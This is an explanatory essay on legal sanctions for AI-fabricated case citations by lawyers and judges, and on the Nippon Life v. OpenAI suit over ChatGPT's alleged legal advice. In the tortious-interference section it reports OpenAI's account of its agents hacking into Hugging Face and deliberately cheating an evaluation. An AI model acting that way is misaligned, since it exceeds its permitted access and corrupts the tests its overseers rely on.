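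Sethi replaced his fake cases and Brigandi deleted his, but both new versions concealed what had been wrong with the old ones. The Ninth Circuit held that substituting a real case does not correct the earlier statement that the fake one existed. A lawyer must immediately tell the court and the other side that a citation was invented and how it got into the filing.

### What an admission is worth

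In *Green Building Initiative, Inc. v. Peacock*, Judge Simon, who sits in the same court as Clarke, imposed no sanction on lawyers who had cited two invented cases in a request for legal fees. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog, contrasts the firm's prompt admission with Brigandi's conduct. Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025) reports that the lawyers and their client gave up the related fees and promised to help educate the profession about AI. Besides being less candid, Couvrette's side had cited 13 more fake cases than the firm had and kept adding them after a warning.

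An admission does not always help so much. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer who had sued Frontier Airlines for racial bias, admitted using AI to draft an appeal brief that cited several nonexistent cases. The Tenth Circuit fined her $1,000 and reported her to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). Hersh paid $1,500 more than Amarsingh, but Elrod's order did not refer her to a regulator, and many lawyers would prefer that penalty. Howe was also candid, but he still lost his fee and faced possible discipline.

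### The Wilson suspension

On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. The court based the suspension on five client matters, although the headline of Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) puts the AI cases first.

In 2025 Wilson represented a security company suing the city of Cleveland. Her response to the city's motion to dismiss cited four cases that do not exist and misrepresented seven real ones. The federal judge ordered her to file copies of the four or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different years, courts or names, and only then admitted that AI had drafted the brief and that she could not find the four.

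The judge fined Wilson $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month, which would have taken two and a half years, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The judge had also required her to send the order to the state court that was taking the case back, and she had not done so.

In another matter, two clients won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against Wilson over her handling of a roof dispute. In total she owed more than $647,000, and the fine for the fake cases was little more than 1 percent of that. Her suspension is therefore a poor guide to how a lawyer with an otherwise clean record would be punished for four invented cases. But it shows how one false brief can lead to several separate violations, since Wilson also evaded the judge's questions and disobeyed the resulting order.

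### The rules behind the penalties

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern federal trial courts, allowed Clarke to sanction Brigandi, who was responsible for the briefs. Because the defendants had asked for sanctions, the rule also allowed an award of their fees. For Murphy, Clarke relied on the local rule about meaningful participation.

Federal appeals courts have separate rules, the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. Rule 46 lets them discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming" a member of the court's bar, and both Elrod and the Ninth Circuit used it. Elrod also invoked the court's inherent power, its authority to protect its proceedings even if no statute or written rule covers the misconduct. In Fletcher, this power covered both the false brief and Hersh's misleading account of how she had written it.

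None of these rules mentions AI. The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks them by signing and filing false law, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. The order itself makes a small mistake by swapping the error rates that Magesh and colleagues found for Westlaw's and Lexis's research tools.

State bars also have rules of professional conduct, most of them based on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary organisation that cannot discipline lawyers. Its Formal Opinion 512, of 29 July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. According to Vaquill AI's summary, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does. They must also check that nothing they submit to a court is false. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them.

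Under the opinion, a lawyer also needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users enter and could reveal it to others. A standard clause in the contract with the client is not enough.

Under ABA Opinion 512, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The Ninth Circuit allows almost no such variation for court filings. It quoted a 2025 California decision, Noland v. Land of the Free, which requires the responsible lawyer to personally read every authority cited. A firm that checks only a sample of citations because it trusts its software might satisfy the opinion for an internal memo, but would violate the California standard if it filed the memo as a brief.

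### Courts that chose not to write an AI rule

After Mata, three judges of the Fifth Circuit drafted a rule that would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and many called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate documents. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

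Elrod defended that choice in Fletcher, writing that the existing rules are well equipped for such cases. In the same opinion she called invented citations a worsening problem. The two statements are compatible if a rule's purpose is to let judges punish false filings, which Rule 46 plainly does. A certificate, however, is meant to make someone check before filing. Hersh might have signed one anyway, given her answers to the court, but a lawyer who did not know that a junior colleague had used AI would at least have had to ask.

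The Ninth Circuit has both restated signers' existing duties and required disclosure of AI use. Since December 2025, a committee note to its rules has explained that a signature means the signer has reviewed the filing and is responsible for its accuracy, however they prepared it. As a punishment, the court also ordered every lawyer at Sethi's firm to state under penalty of perjury, in all filings for two years, whether they used AI and which tool. The Fifth Circuit had considered a milder disclosure requirement for everyone.

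The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* warns that fabricated material is a ground for striking a filing and for sanctions. Its definition of fabricated material includes a real case cited for a point not reasonably related to that case, so it would cover Udo and Lai, which a rule limited to nonexistent cases would miss.

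### Whether penalties deter

The tracker that Demir cites shows that known cases have kept increasing despite the penalties. In February 2026, Elrod counted 239 cases involving American lawyers in Charlotin's database. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that false citations first reached that court in June, six months after Clarke's first order.

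Known cases could rise even if each user became more careful, because more lawyers and litigants use AI every year and judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes. A rise therefore does not prove that the penalties failed. Sanctions also come late. Brigandi's side filed its briefs between January and May 2025, and Hersh filed hers three months before Clarke's order, so neither could have learned from the order. Testing whether penalties work would require comparing how often AI-assisted filings contain false law before and after a well-publicised penalty, but nobody knows how many such filings there are.

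Larger fines may still do little. Clarke's argument depends on lawyers knowing the risk and accepting it. If a court notices one invented case in ten, the Oregon fine averages $50 per invented case, less than many lawyers charge for a quarter of an hour, and a calculating lawyer might well take the chance. But Schwartz, Howe and Sethi did not describe making such a calculation. They had trusted a program or a subordinate, and a fine cannot easily deter someone who does not think they are taking a risk.

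The amounts are also hard to predict. At Oregon's rates, Hersh would have been fined $16,000 for the 16 quotations alone. Even Oregon's rates are flexible. In March 2026, the state appeals court calculated a minimum of $16,500 for a brief in a dispute with the state's liquor and cannabis commission, but limited the fine to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and introduced new office procedures. Yet the lawyer had known about the false citations for seven months and addressed them only when the judges asked in person, according to an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Fines also have little force when lawyers do not pay them, as with Wilson and, at least until June, Brigandi.

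Some judges have imposed heavier sanctions. In Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco found that lawyer Joshua Watkins had repeatedly and deliberately misled the court about his misuse of AI. The case led to sanctions of $47,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026). In California, Sepideh Ardestani denied that AI had caused the errors in a motion, and the bar court suspended her for a year, of which she had to serve 30 days. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the state bar has charged two more lawyers. A suspension is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense, and it protects other clients while it lasts.

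Better detection might deter more than heavier penalties. Opponents are in the best position to catch invented citations, but they do not always check. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in Sethi's brief. In a Minnesota case that Thiele quotes, a judge criticised a lawyer for failing to look up the other side's citations, and wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense". In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Judge Sharion Aycock responded on 8 June 2026 by taking the four lawyers involved off the case. Two of them came from outside Mississippi, and she also banned those two from her district for two years.

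## Shahid v. Esaam (2025): invented cases in a judge's order

In a Georgia divorce case, nobody caught two invented decisions before the trial judge cited them in an order refusing to reopen the case. The husband's lawyer then defended the order on appeal with more invented cases. On 30 June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside the order and penalised the lawyer.

### How the cases got into the order

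Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and served his wife by publication, printing a public notice instead of delivering the papers to her. Georgia law permits this only after a diligent search for the person. The court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 his former wife, Nimat Shahid, asked the court to reopen the case. She said that she had moved to Texas after they separated and that he had not made a reasonable effort to find her. If she was right, the court may have had no power over her, which would make its judgment void.

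Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request with seven citations, none of which appears to lead to a real case. Two of them, Epps and Hodge, were the only cases cited in the order that denied Shahid's request. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeal court that the order "purports to have been prepared" by Lynch.

Shahid pointed out the two fake cases on appeal, and Lynch's brief did not respond. The brief contained 15 case citations. Seven of the cases do not exist, and four are real decisions that are unrelated to what Lynch cited them for. Lynch cited one invented case, Johnson v. Johnson, to support a request for legal fees for the appeal. Georgia's appeal courts have held for more than 30 years that the statute Lynch relied on does not cover such fees.

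Lynch also argued that the court could not review the judge's findings because Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the fake cases rebutted this presumption and made meaningful review impossible. The court therefore ordered a new hearing without deciding whether Esaam had searched properly for his wife. It made Lynch pay Shahid $2,500, the most its rules allow.

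### AI suspected but not proved

The court thought the irregularities in Lynch's filings suggested AI use, but wrote that it could "only speculate" about the brief. It made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the fake cases into the order, because a Georgia appeal court corrects errors of law and does not settle disputed facts.

A footnote puts the share of bad citations in the brief at 73 percent and calls this consistent with a general-purpose language model, since researchers had found such models wrong at least 75 percent of the time about a court's core ruling. The similarity is weak evidence of AI use because the 73 percent comes from one brief and counts irrelevant real cases along with invented ones, while the 75 percent measures wrong answers to test questions put to older models. The form of the citations is better evidence. For example, Lynch's brief gave two references for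 "Miller v. Miller", and one of them leads to Miller v. State, a criminal appeal.

### Why judges sign lawyers' drafts

In many American trial courts, a judge decides a motion and then signs an order drafted by one of the lawyers, usually the winning side's. This saves time for judges with hundreds of cases and little help, and most such orders are routine. Mixon, in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, recalls reviewing many documents of this kind as managing attorney at a California appeal court, and checking whether the citations supported the propositions they were cited for.

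A judge who skips that check may be checking only whether the draft records the right result. The case names may also look familiar because the lawyer used them in an earlier filing. The order in Shahid repeated Epps and Hodge, which Lynch's own response had already introduced, so the judge did not need to receive them directly from a chatbot.

The other side can often comment on a draft order, but a California dispute over a dog shows that this may give little protection. *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, an article by the law firm AALRR, reports that the trial court refused Joan Pablo Torres Campos custody of the dog and visits to it. His own lawyer drafted the order against him, and it repeated fabricated citations that neither side nor the court had checked. He first complained about the "invented case law" in his second attempt to revive an appeal that the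 court had dismissed because his lawyer missed a deadline.

### H. C. v. Contreras: the judge had a warning

The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) describes a worse failure, because the trial judge in Fresno County knew of the problem before ruling. A mother had asked for an order to protect her young son from his father, who she said had hit the boy. The father denied it. After four days of evidence, his lawyer filed a closing brief with two serious errors.

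The brief cited "Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788", which does not exist. A 2004 decision has that name, but it concerns a change to a custody order. The citation itself was suspicious because California's reports were still in their fourth series in 2009, so a 2005 case could not have appeared in the fifth.

The lawyer also misstated section 6203 of the Family Code. The section lists four kinds of abuse, and any one of them is enough:

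- causing or trying to cause bodily injury, intentionally or recklessly
- sexual assault
- making someone reasonably fear imminent serious injury
- behaviour that a court can prohibit under another section, such as harassment

The brief's more damaging error was probably treating fear of imminent serious injury as a requirement in every case. The mother alleged that the father had struck the child, which would count as abuse under the statute whether or not anyone feared another attack.

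The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge, Irene Luna, about both errors. Luna nevertheless ruled for the father in a passage that reproduces his lawyer's text, including a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal court called the copy verbatim except that "Bethany" was changed to "Mother". In the passages the court prints, however, the ruling also omits "objectively" before "reasonable". Someone therefore edited the text at least lightly but left the nonexistent case in.

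On 28 May 2026 the appeal court reversed the judgment and sent the case to a different judge. It also faulted Luna for never answering the mother's request for a full statement of reasons. It quoted the rules against misleading a judge when it discussed the father's lawyer, but imposed no penalty in the opinion.

The opinion never mentions AI. The false citation looks like a language model's work, but nobody has established where it came from. Nothing suggests that Luna used a chatbot, and copying from the brief would be enough to explain the error.

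### Two federal judges and their staff

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers reported errors in them. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October asking whether AI was responsible. One letter listed the errors reported in Judge Julien Neals's opinion (Grassley, 2025), and the other listed those in Judge Henry Wingate's order (Grassley, 2025). Our Tupelo's *US Senate chairman Grassley asks federal judge in Mississippi to explain* adds that Wingate's order referred to a case that does not exist.

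| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, 30 June | Temporary order pausing a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools, 20 July |
| Reported errors | Quotations missing from the sources cited for them; motions to dismiss described as denied when judges had granted them | People who were not parties; misquoted state law; declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case |
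| AI use the judge described | A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research | A law clerk used Perplexity to help draft the order from public court documents |
| Correction | Withdrawn 23 July, new opinion 19 August | Replaced 23 July |

Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had broken both the judge's rules and the law school's, and had told nobody. The judge's ban on generative AI had been only verbal. Wingate (2025) did not say that the clerk had broken any rule. An early draft had gone onto the public docket without the usual checks, and both judges blamed that failure of review more than the software.

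These are the judges' own accounts, and the two letters share some sentences almost word for word. An intern's unauthorised research explains how false quotations got into a draft, but neither letter explains who released the draft or how it got past the judge.

Wingate was also slow to explain the mistakes. On 1 August he called them "clerical" and refused to say more. Grassley contrasted this with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain false citations under oath. Wingate later said that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. But a declaration is evidence, so relying on one from a person unconnected with the case is more serious than a typographical error.

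Both judges removed their faulty rulings the day after the defendants raised the errors. A footnote in Neals's new opinion says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but does not mention ChatGPT. Courts have expected lawyers to explain how false material got into a filing, and the footnote does not explain enough to meet that standard.

Known cases involving judges are still rare. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, cites a tracker that had recorded 16 judges among 1,345 incidents by April 2026. The true number may be higher, because a lawyer has to be fairly confident before accusing the judge who is deciding the client's case.

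### Why an error in a judgment does more harm

A judge can disregard a false case cited in a brief, but when a judgment relies on one, the losing party usually has to appeal to undo the decision. Shahid needed the appeal court's permission to appeal. In Contreras, the reversal came more than 17 months after the trial court's tentative ruling, and the mother still did not have a decision based on the correct law. People who cannot pay for an appeal may have to accept the result, or may never look up the cases because they trust an order signed by a judge.

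The appeal court in Contreras relied on the published decision in the California dog case, which held that a judge who relies "in material part" on fictional cases abuses the court's discretion, even if real law might have supported the same result. Mixon would go further and have courts reverse automatically, whether or not the fake authority affected the outcome. This rule would be simple and would spare the losing party from having to prove what the judge was thinking. But it could also force people through a second hearing because of one stray citation in an otherwise sound ruling. Asking whether the fake case mattered to the reasoning seems better, provided the court resolves doubts in favour of the person who lost. Both approaches give the same result in Shahid, since the order cited no real cases.

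Other people can also cite a judgment that contains a fake case. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title phrase for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. A reader has more reason to believe Epps is real after finding it in a signed order than after getting it from a chatbot. Few people are likely to read a Georgia divorce order, but lawyers regularly search for and cite federal opinions like the one in CorMedix, even though these do not bind other courts.

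Neals and Wingate both gave this danger as their reason for taking the faulty rulings off the public docket. But removal makes it harder for the public to see what went wrong. Wingate refused to put the original back, although a copy remains attached to a motion in the case. Leaving the ruling on the docket with a prominent warning would have met both concerns, though databases may miss the warning, as they did with the Varghese text from Mata.

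### Rules for judges and their staff

Neals now has a written ban on generative AI for clerks and interns, and says he has strengthened the review of draft opinions. In Wingate's chambers, a second law clerk must review every draft before the judge sees it, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printouts should expose an invented case, but catching the wrong parties or the four unexplained declarations would have required comparing the draft with the court's own file.

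Both judges say the drafts bypassed the several levels of review they already had. Another level will help only if something stops unreviewed drafts from reaching the docket. Wingate's printouts may also help with this, because a draft without them is visibly unfinished.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, after both faulty rulings. It recommends checking all AI output independently and considering whether to disclose AI use, and cautions against delegating decisions to AI. The guidance is temporary, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* quotes Grassley's call for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies. Demir notes that California already requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinations.

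Some rules outside the United States are stricter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, describes a July 2025 policy by the High Court of Kerala, in India, that bars district judges from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning. The policy allows them for translation and administrative work if someone verifies the output. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges research or apply the law as high-risk.

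English judges may use AI, but Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* notes that their guidance warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, says that AI will support judges' decisions but not replace them. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges must verify and approve every AI output and may use only approved tools with web access turned off. Such tools may be suitable for summarising documents a judge supplies, but they cannot look up cases online.

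The English judiciary has piloted AI tools for tasks such as summaries, chronologies and document analysis, examining how reliable they were and how much checking people had to do. Rose reports that the lessons shaped the statement, but gives no error rates. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review which found that the justice system measures AI's performance by efficiency and not by whether it helps people with legal problems.

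None of the courts discussed here seems to have published a test of whether its safeguards catch false law. A court could run one by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. The drafts should include misdescribed real cases as well as invented ones, since a clerk can print a real decision without noticing that it does not support the point.

The false law in Shahid and Contreras appears to have come from the lawyers' filings. If so, rules on judges' own use of AI would also have made no difference in either case. A court could instead require any lawyer who drafts an order to attach the decisions the order cites, as Wingate now requires of his staff. Lynch could not have attached Epps or Hodge, because both cases were invented.

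## Nippon Life v. OpenAI (2026): whether the maker answers for the advice

People who file false law in court are held responsible for it, whether they are taxpayers like Harber or lawyers like those in Ayinde. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, the US subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, wants the AI's maker held responsible too. On 4 March 2026 it sued OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago, claiming that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence and led a woman to break a settlement. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes the case as apparently one of the first to accuse an AI company directly of unauthorised practice of law.

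OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May. That request was still pending on 9 October, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. No court has yet found that OpenAI did anything wrong in this case.

### A settlement and a second opinion

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, a logistics company whose group policy with Nippon Life covered long-term disability. She claimed benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer stopped paying in November 2021 because it had decided that she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and settled in January 2024. She gave up every claim connected with the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice.

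On 3 January 2025 she told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied four days later that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT concluded he was. She then fired her lawyers. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT went on to suggest arguments for reopening the case and to draft the motion she filed.

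The motion relied on Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court set aside a final judgment for certain reasons, so ChatGPT had not invented the procedure. But one of the motion's two main arguments, that Dela Torre's own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, cited Rule 60(b)(3), which covers misconduct by an opposing party. As in Khan, the rule was real but did not fit the facts. The judge refused to reopen the case on 13 February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

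Dela Torre had begun a second lawsuit the day before, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. By the insurer's count, she followed her first motion with 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. In the second case, she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. Nippon Life says the two cases cost it about $300,000. It wants OpenAI to repay that sum and pay $10 million in punitive damages, and it seeks an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

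The settlement, the filings and the judge's refusal are on the court record, but ChatGPT's part in them is mostly allegation. Dela Torre has called ChatGPT a tool designed to help people like her, but *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the insurer has obtained her chats. Much of Nippon Life's evidence is stylistic, such as a scales-of-justice icon that appears in both her filings and ChatGPT's answers. This is good evidence of who drafted the documents, but it does not show what ChatGPT advised her to do.

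### A case that half exists

In April 2025 Dela Torre cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F.Supp.2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013)" as a case in which a federal court in South Carolina refused to send a dispute over employee benefits to arbitration. Nippon Life looked up the citation and found a Tennessee ruling on overtime pay at page 602 and a discrimination case at page 609. It then asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with Carr v. Gateway, and ChatGPT gave the same volume, page and year. The insurer concluded that the decision existed only in Dela Torre's papers and ChatGPT's answers.

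Bayles found that the case was "not entirely invented". Garman's *Carr v. Gateway, Inc* (2011) explains that the Supreme Court of Illinois did decide a case of that name. William Carr had bought a computer and claimed that Gateway had misrepresented its speed. Gateway wanted arbitration, but the contract named a single arbitration body, which had stopped taking consumer disputes. The court held that this body was integral to the agreement, so the arbitration clause failed.

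Dela Torre's citation therefore had the right name and roughly the right outcome, with the wrong court, year, subject and reason. The real opinion discusses a South Carolina nursing-home case at some length, which may explain the "D.S.C.", though this is only a guess. Someone who searched for the name alone would have found a genuine decision refusing arbitration and might have stopped there. (The insurer's complaint has a slip of its own. It dates Park v. Kim, a 2024 ruling about a lawyer's invented citation, to 2025.)

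This citation can account for only a small part of the $300,000. Dela Torre used the citation more than two months after the judge had refused to reopen the first case, and most of the insurer's complaint is about the number of filings and their lack of any legal purpose.

### Interfering with a contract

Nippon Life's first claim is tortious interference, which means wrongfully causing someone to break a contract with another party. Illinois law requires five things.

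| What Nippon Life must prove | What it alleges |
|---|---|
| A valid contract | The settlement of January 2024 |
| OpenAI knew about it | Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT |
| OpenAI intentionally and unjustifiably induced a breach | ChatGPT supplied arguments and a draft motion, and OpenAI had designed it to keep users engaged |
| The breach resulted from OpenAI's wrongful conduct | Dela Torre used that help to reopen the dispute and sue again |
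| Damage | About $300,000 in costs and legal fees |

OpenAI's main argument is that ChatGPT cannot know about a settlement or intend to disrupt one, because it predicts a suitable sequence of words. Nippon Life replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It also argued that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew of the chats because it monitors them.

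The monitoring argument looks weak. The complaint describes automated systems that scan for harmful content and human reviewers who assess the quality of answers, but neither suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's settlement.

Nippon Life has also cited legal scholars who found that AI agents behave in ways the law associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy. OpenAI responded that the test is whether the AI desired the outcome. Kalish reports that the insurer then filed OpenAI's own account of how its agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal and as acting deliberately to cheat an evaluation. That description is awkward for OpenAI because its lawyers describe ChatGPT as a predictor of words. But the behaviour of agents pursuing a goal over many steps is poor evidence of what a chatbot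 intended when it answered a user in early 2025, and engineers often use words like "hyperfocused" as shorthand for behaviour.

Another difficulty for Nippon Life is that, by its own dates, Dela Torre told Probst she wanted to reopen the case four days before she allegedly showed ChatGPT his reply. ChatGPT may have made her more determined and made the motion possible, and persuasion can count as inducement. But to win, Nippon Life will probably have to show that she would otherwise have accepted her lawyer's answer.

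### Helping someone misuse the courts

The second claim is abuse of process. Nippon Life first has to show that Dela Torre had an ulterior purpose and used the court's procedures improperly. It alleges that she wanted revenge. Its examples include a subpoena in a case the court had dismissed a year earlier, and a demand for proof that the insurer's lawyer was injured, filed after the judge had given the lawyer more time.

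Nippon Life must also show that OpenAI is liable for helping her. It argues that someone with no legal training and painful hands could not have filed so much without ChatGPT. This is plausible, and the National Law Review notes that the court could decide the claim without settling whether a chatbot can practise law. However, the complaint relies on decisions from outside Illinois to extend liability to helpers, and by its own summary those decisions cover people who "knowingly" took part or who advised the abuse. The dispute over what OpenAI or ChatGPT knew therefore matters to this claim too.

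OpenAI places the responsibility on Dela Torre. In a filing quoted by RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that she was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her cases could deal with any improper arguments. That judge could have restricted her filings, as courts in Florida and Canada have done with other litigants, but such an order usually comes after the other side has paid to answer many filings.

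### Whether a chatbot can practise law

The third claim is the unauthorised practice of law. Nippon Life relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, under which no "person" may practise law without a licence. The state's supreme court has long defined practice to include preparing court papers and giving clients legal advice. The insurer argues that ChatGPT did both, and neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI has a licence.

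OpenAI answers that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not use any legal knowledge or skill. This addresses the allegation that ChatGPT practised law, but not whether OpenAI, a corporation, did so by selling the service. Illinois has a separate 1917 law against corporations practising law, which Kalish thinks fits the facts better, but Nippon Life did not include it in the complaint.

Kalish also writes that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. Courts have been less consistent about products. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that a non-lawyer was convicted in 1967 over a best-selling book of estate-planning advice, but that the conviction was overturned on free-speech grounds. In Janson v. LegalZoom, a federal court in Missouri let customers pursue a claim against a company whose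 software filled in legal documents. The judge held that using a program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". But LegalZoom's employees also reviewed the documents, and no OpenAI employee is said to have read Dela Torre's.

American lawyers usually draw the line between legal information, which anyone may give, and legal advice. Two questions that Dela Torre could have asked show the difference:

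- "When can a federal court reopen a case that has settled?"
- "Here are my settlement and my lawyer's email. Can I reopen my case, and what should I file?"

The first answer would be the same for anybody, and a library book could supply it. The second requires someone to apply the law to her documents and recommend a course of action. A book cannot do that, but a chatbot will try once the user adds the facts, often in the same conversation. Drafting the motion goes further, since the Illinois definition expressly covers court papers.

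Answers on the safe side of the line are also less useful. A correct general account of Rule 60(b) might have left Dela Torre believing that the rule covered her complaint about her own lawyers, while a good adviser would have told her that it did not.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A precedent from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which also decided the Geismayrs' case, might seem to help Nippon Life. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

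In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The chatbot had linked to a page that stated the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another.

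Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what type of program its chatbot was, and the type made no difference to the result. Moffatt used the chatbot in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older system with scripted answers.

Moffatt had a much easier claim than Nippon Life. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but no intent. An airline owes its customers reasonable care when it describes its own fares, and Moffatt bought tickets relying on what it said. Nippon Life did not use the chatbot or rely on its answers, and its loss came from Dela Torre's decisions to file. A suit by Dela Torre herself, claiming that bad advice had cost her money, would be a closer parallel, but OpenAI would then point to the terms she had accepted.

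### What the terms say

OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Since 29 October 2025, its usage policy has also barred people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved (AI Law Wiki, *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). Google also warns users against relying on AI for legal advice, and xAI's terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting a person's legal rights (Tangermann, *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer*).

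Nippon Life treats the October change to OpenAI's terms as a sign that the company had earlier tolerated legal assistance. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* considers whether the change is an admission or a defence. The change is weak as an admission because companies often tighten their terms to reduce risk, and American evidence rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove earlier fault. Mark McCreary, co-chair of the AI practice at the law firm Fox Rothschild, told Bayles that the new terms will probably protect OpenAI against claims involving later users.

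OpenAI's terms of use should protect it best against claims by its users. A user's opponent, such as Nippon Life, never agreed to them, and a company cannot exempt itself from a licensing law by contract. The terms also restrict what users may ask for, but they don't necessarily change how ChatGPT responds. If it still drafts a motion on request, a court may give the prohibition little weight.

Lawmakers and regulators are taking different approaches. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a New York bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. Forrest and Caravello's *Containment and Counsel* identifies it as S. 7263A. Berman's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* contrasts Nippon Life's suit with Colorado's more permissive approach.

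### Who would lose the help

The best argument for making providers liable is that they can prevent errors that users cannot see. A lawyer had given Dela Torre the correct answer, but she allegedly rejected it because of a chatbot's responses. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". A lawyer who says yes too easily risks losing their licence and reputation. OpenAI collects subscription fees whether or not the chatbot's advice is sound, while the opposing party pays to answer the filings.

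But many people have no lawyer. The United States guarantees no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, and the corporation reported in 2022 that about half of the 1.9 million requests for help it receives each year are turned away for lack of resources. Some of these people can use AI well. Tangermann describes Staci Dennett, a fitness business owner in New Mexico who negotiated a debt settlement after telling ChatGPT to act as a Harvard law professor and criticize her arguments harshly.

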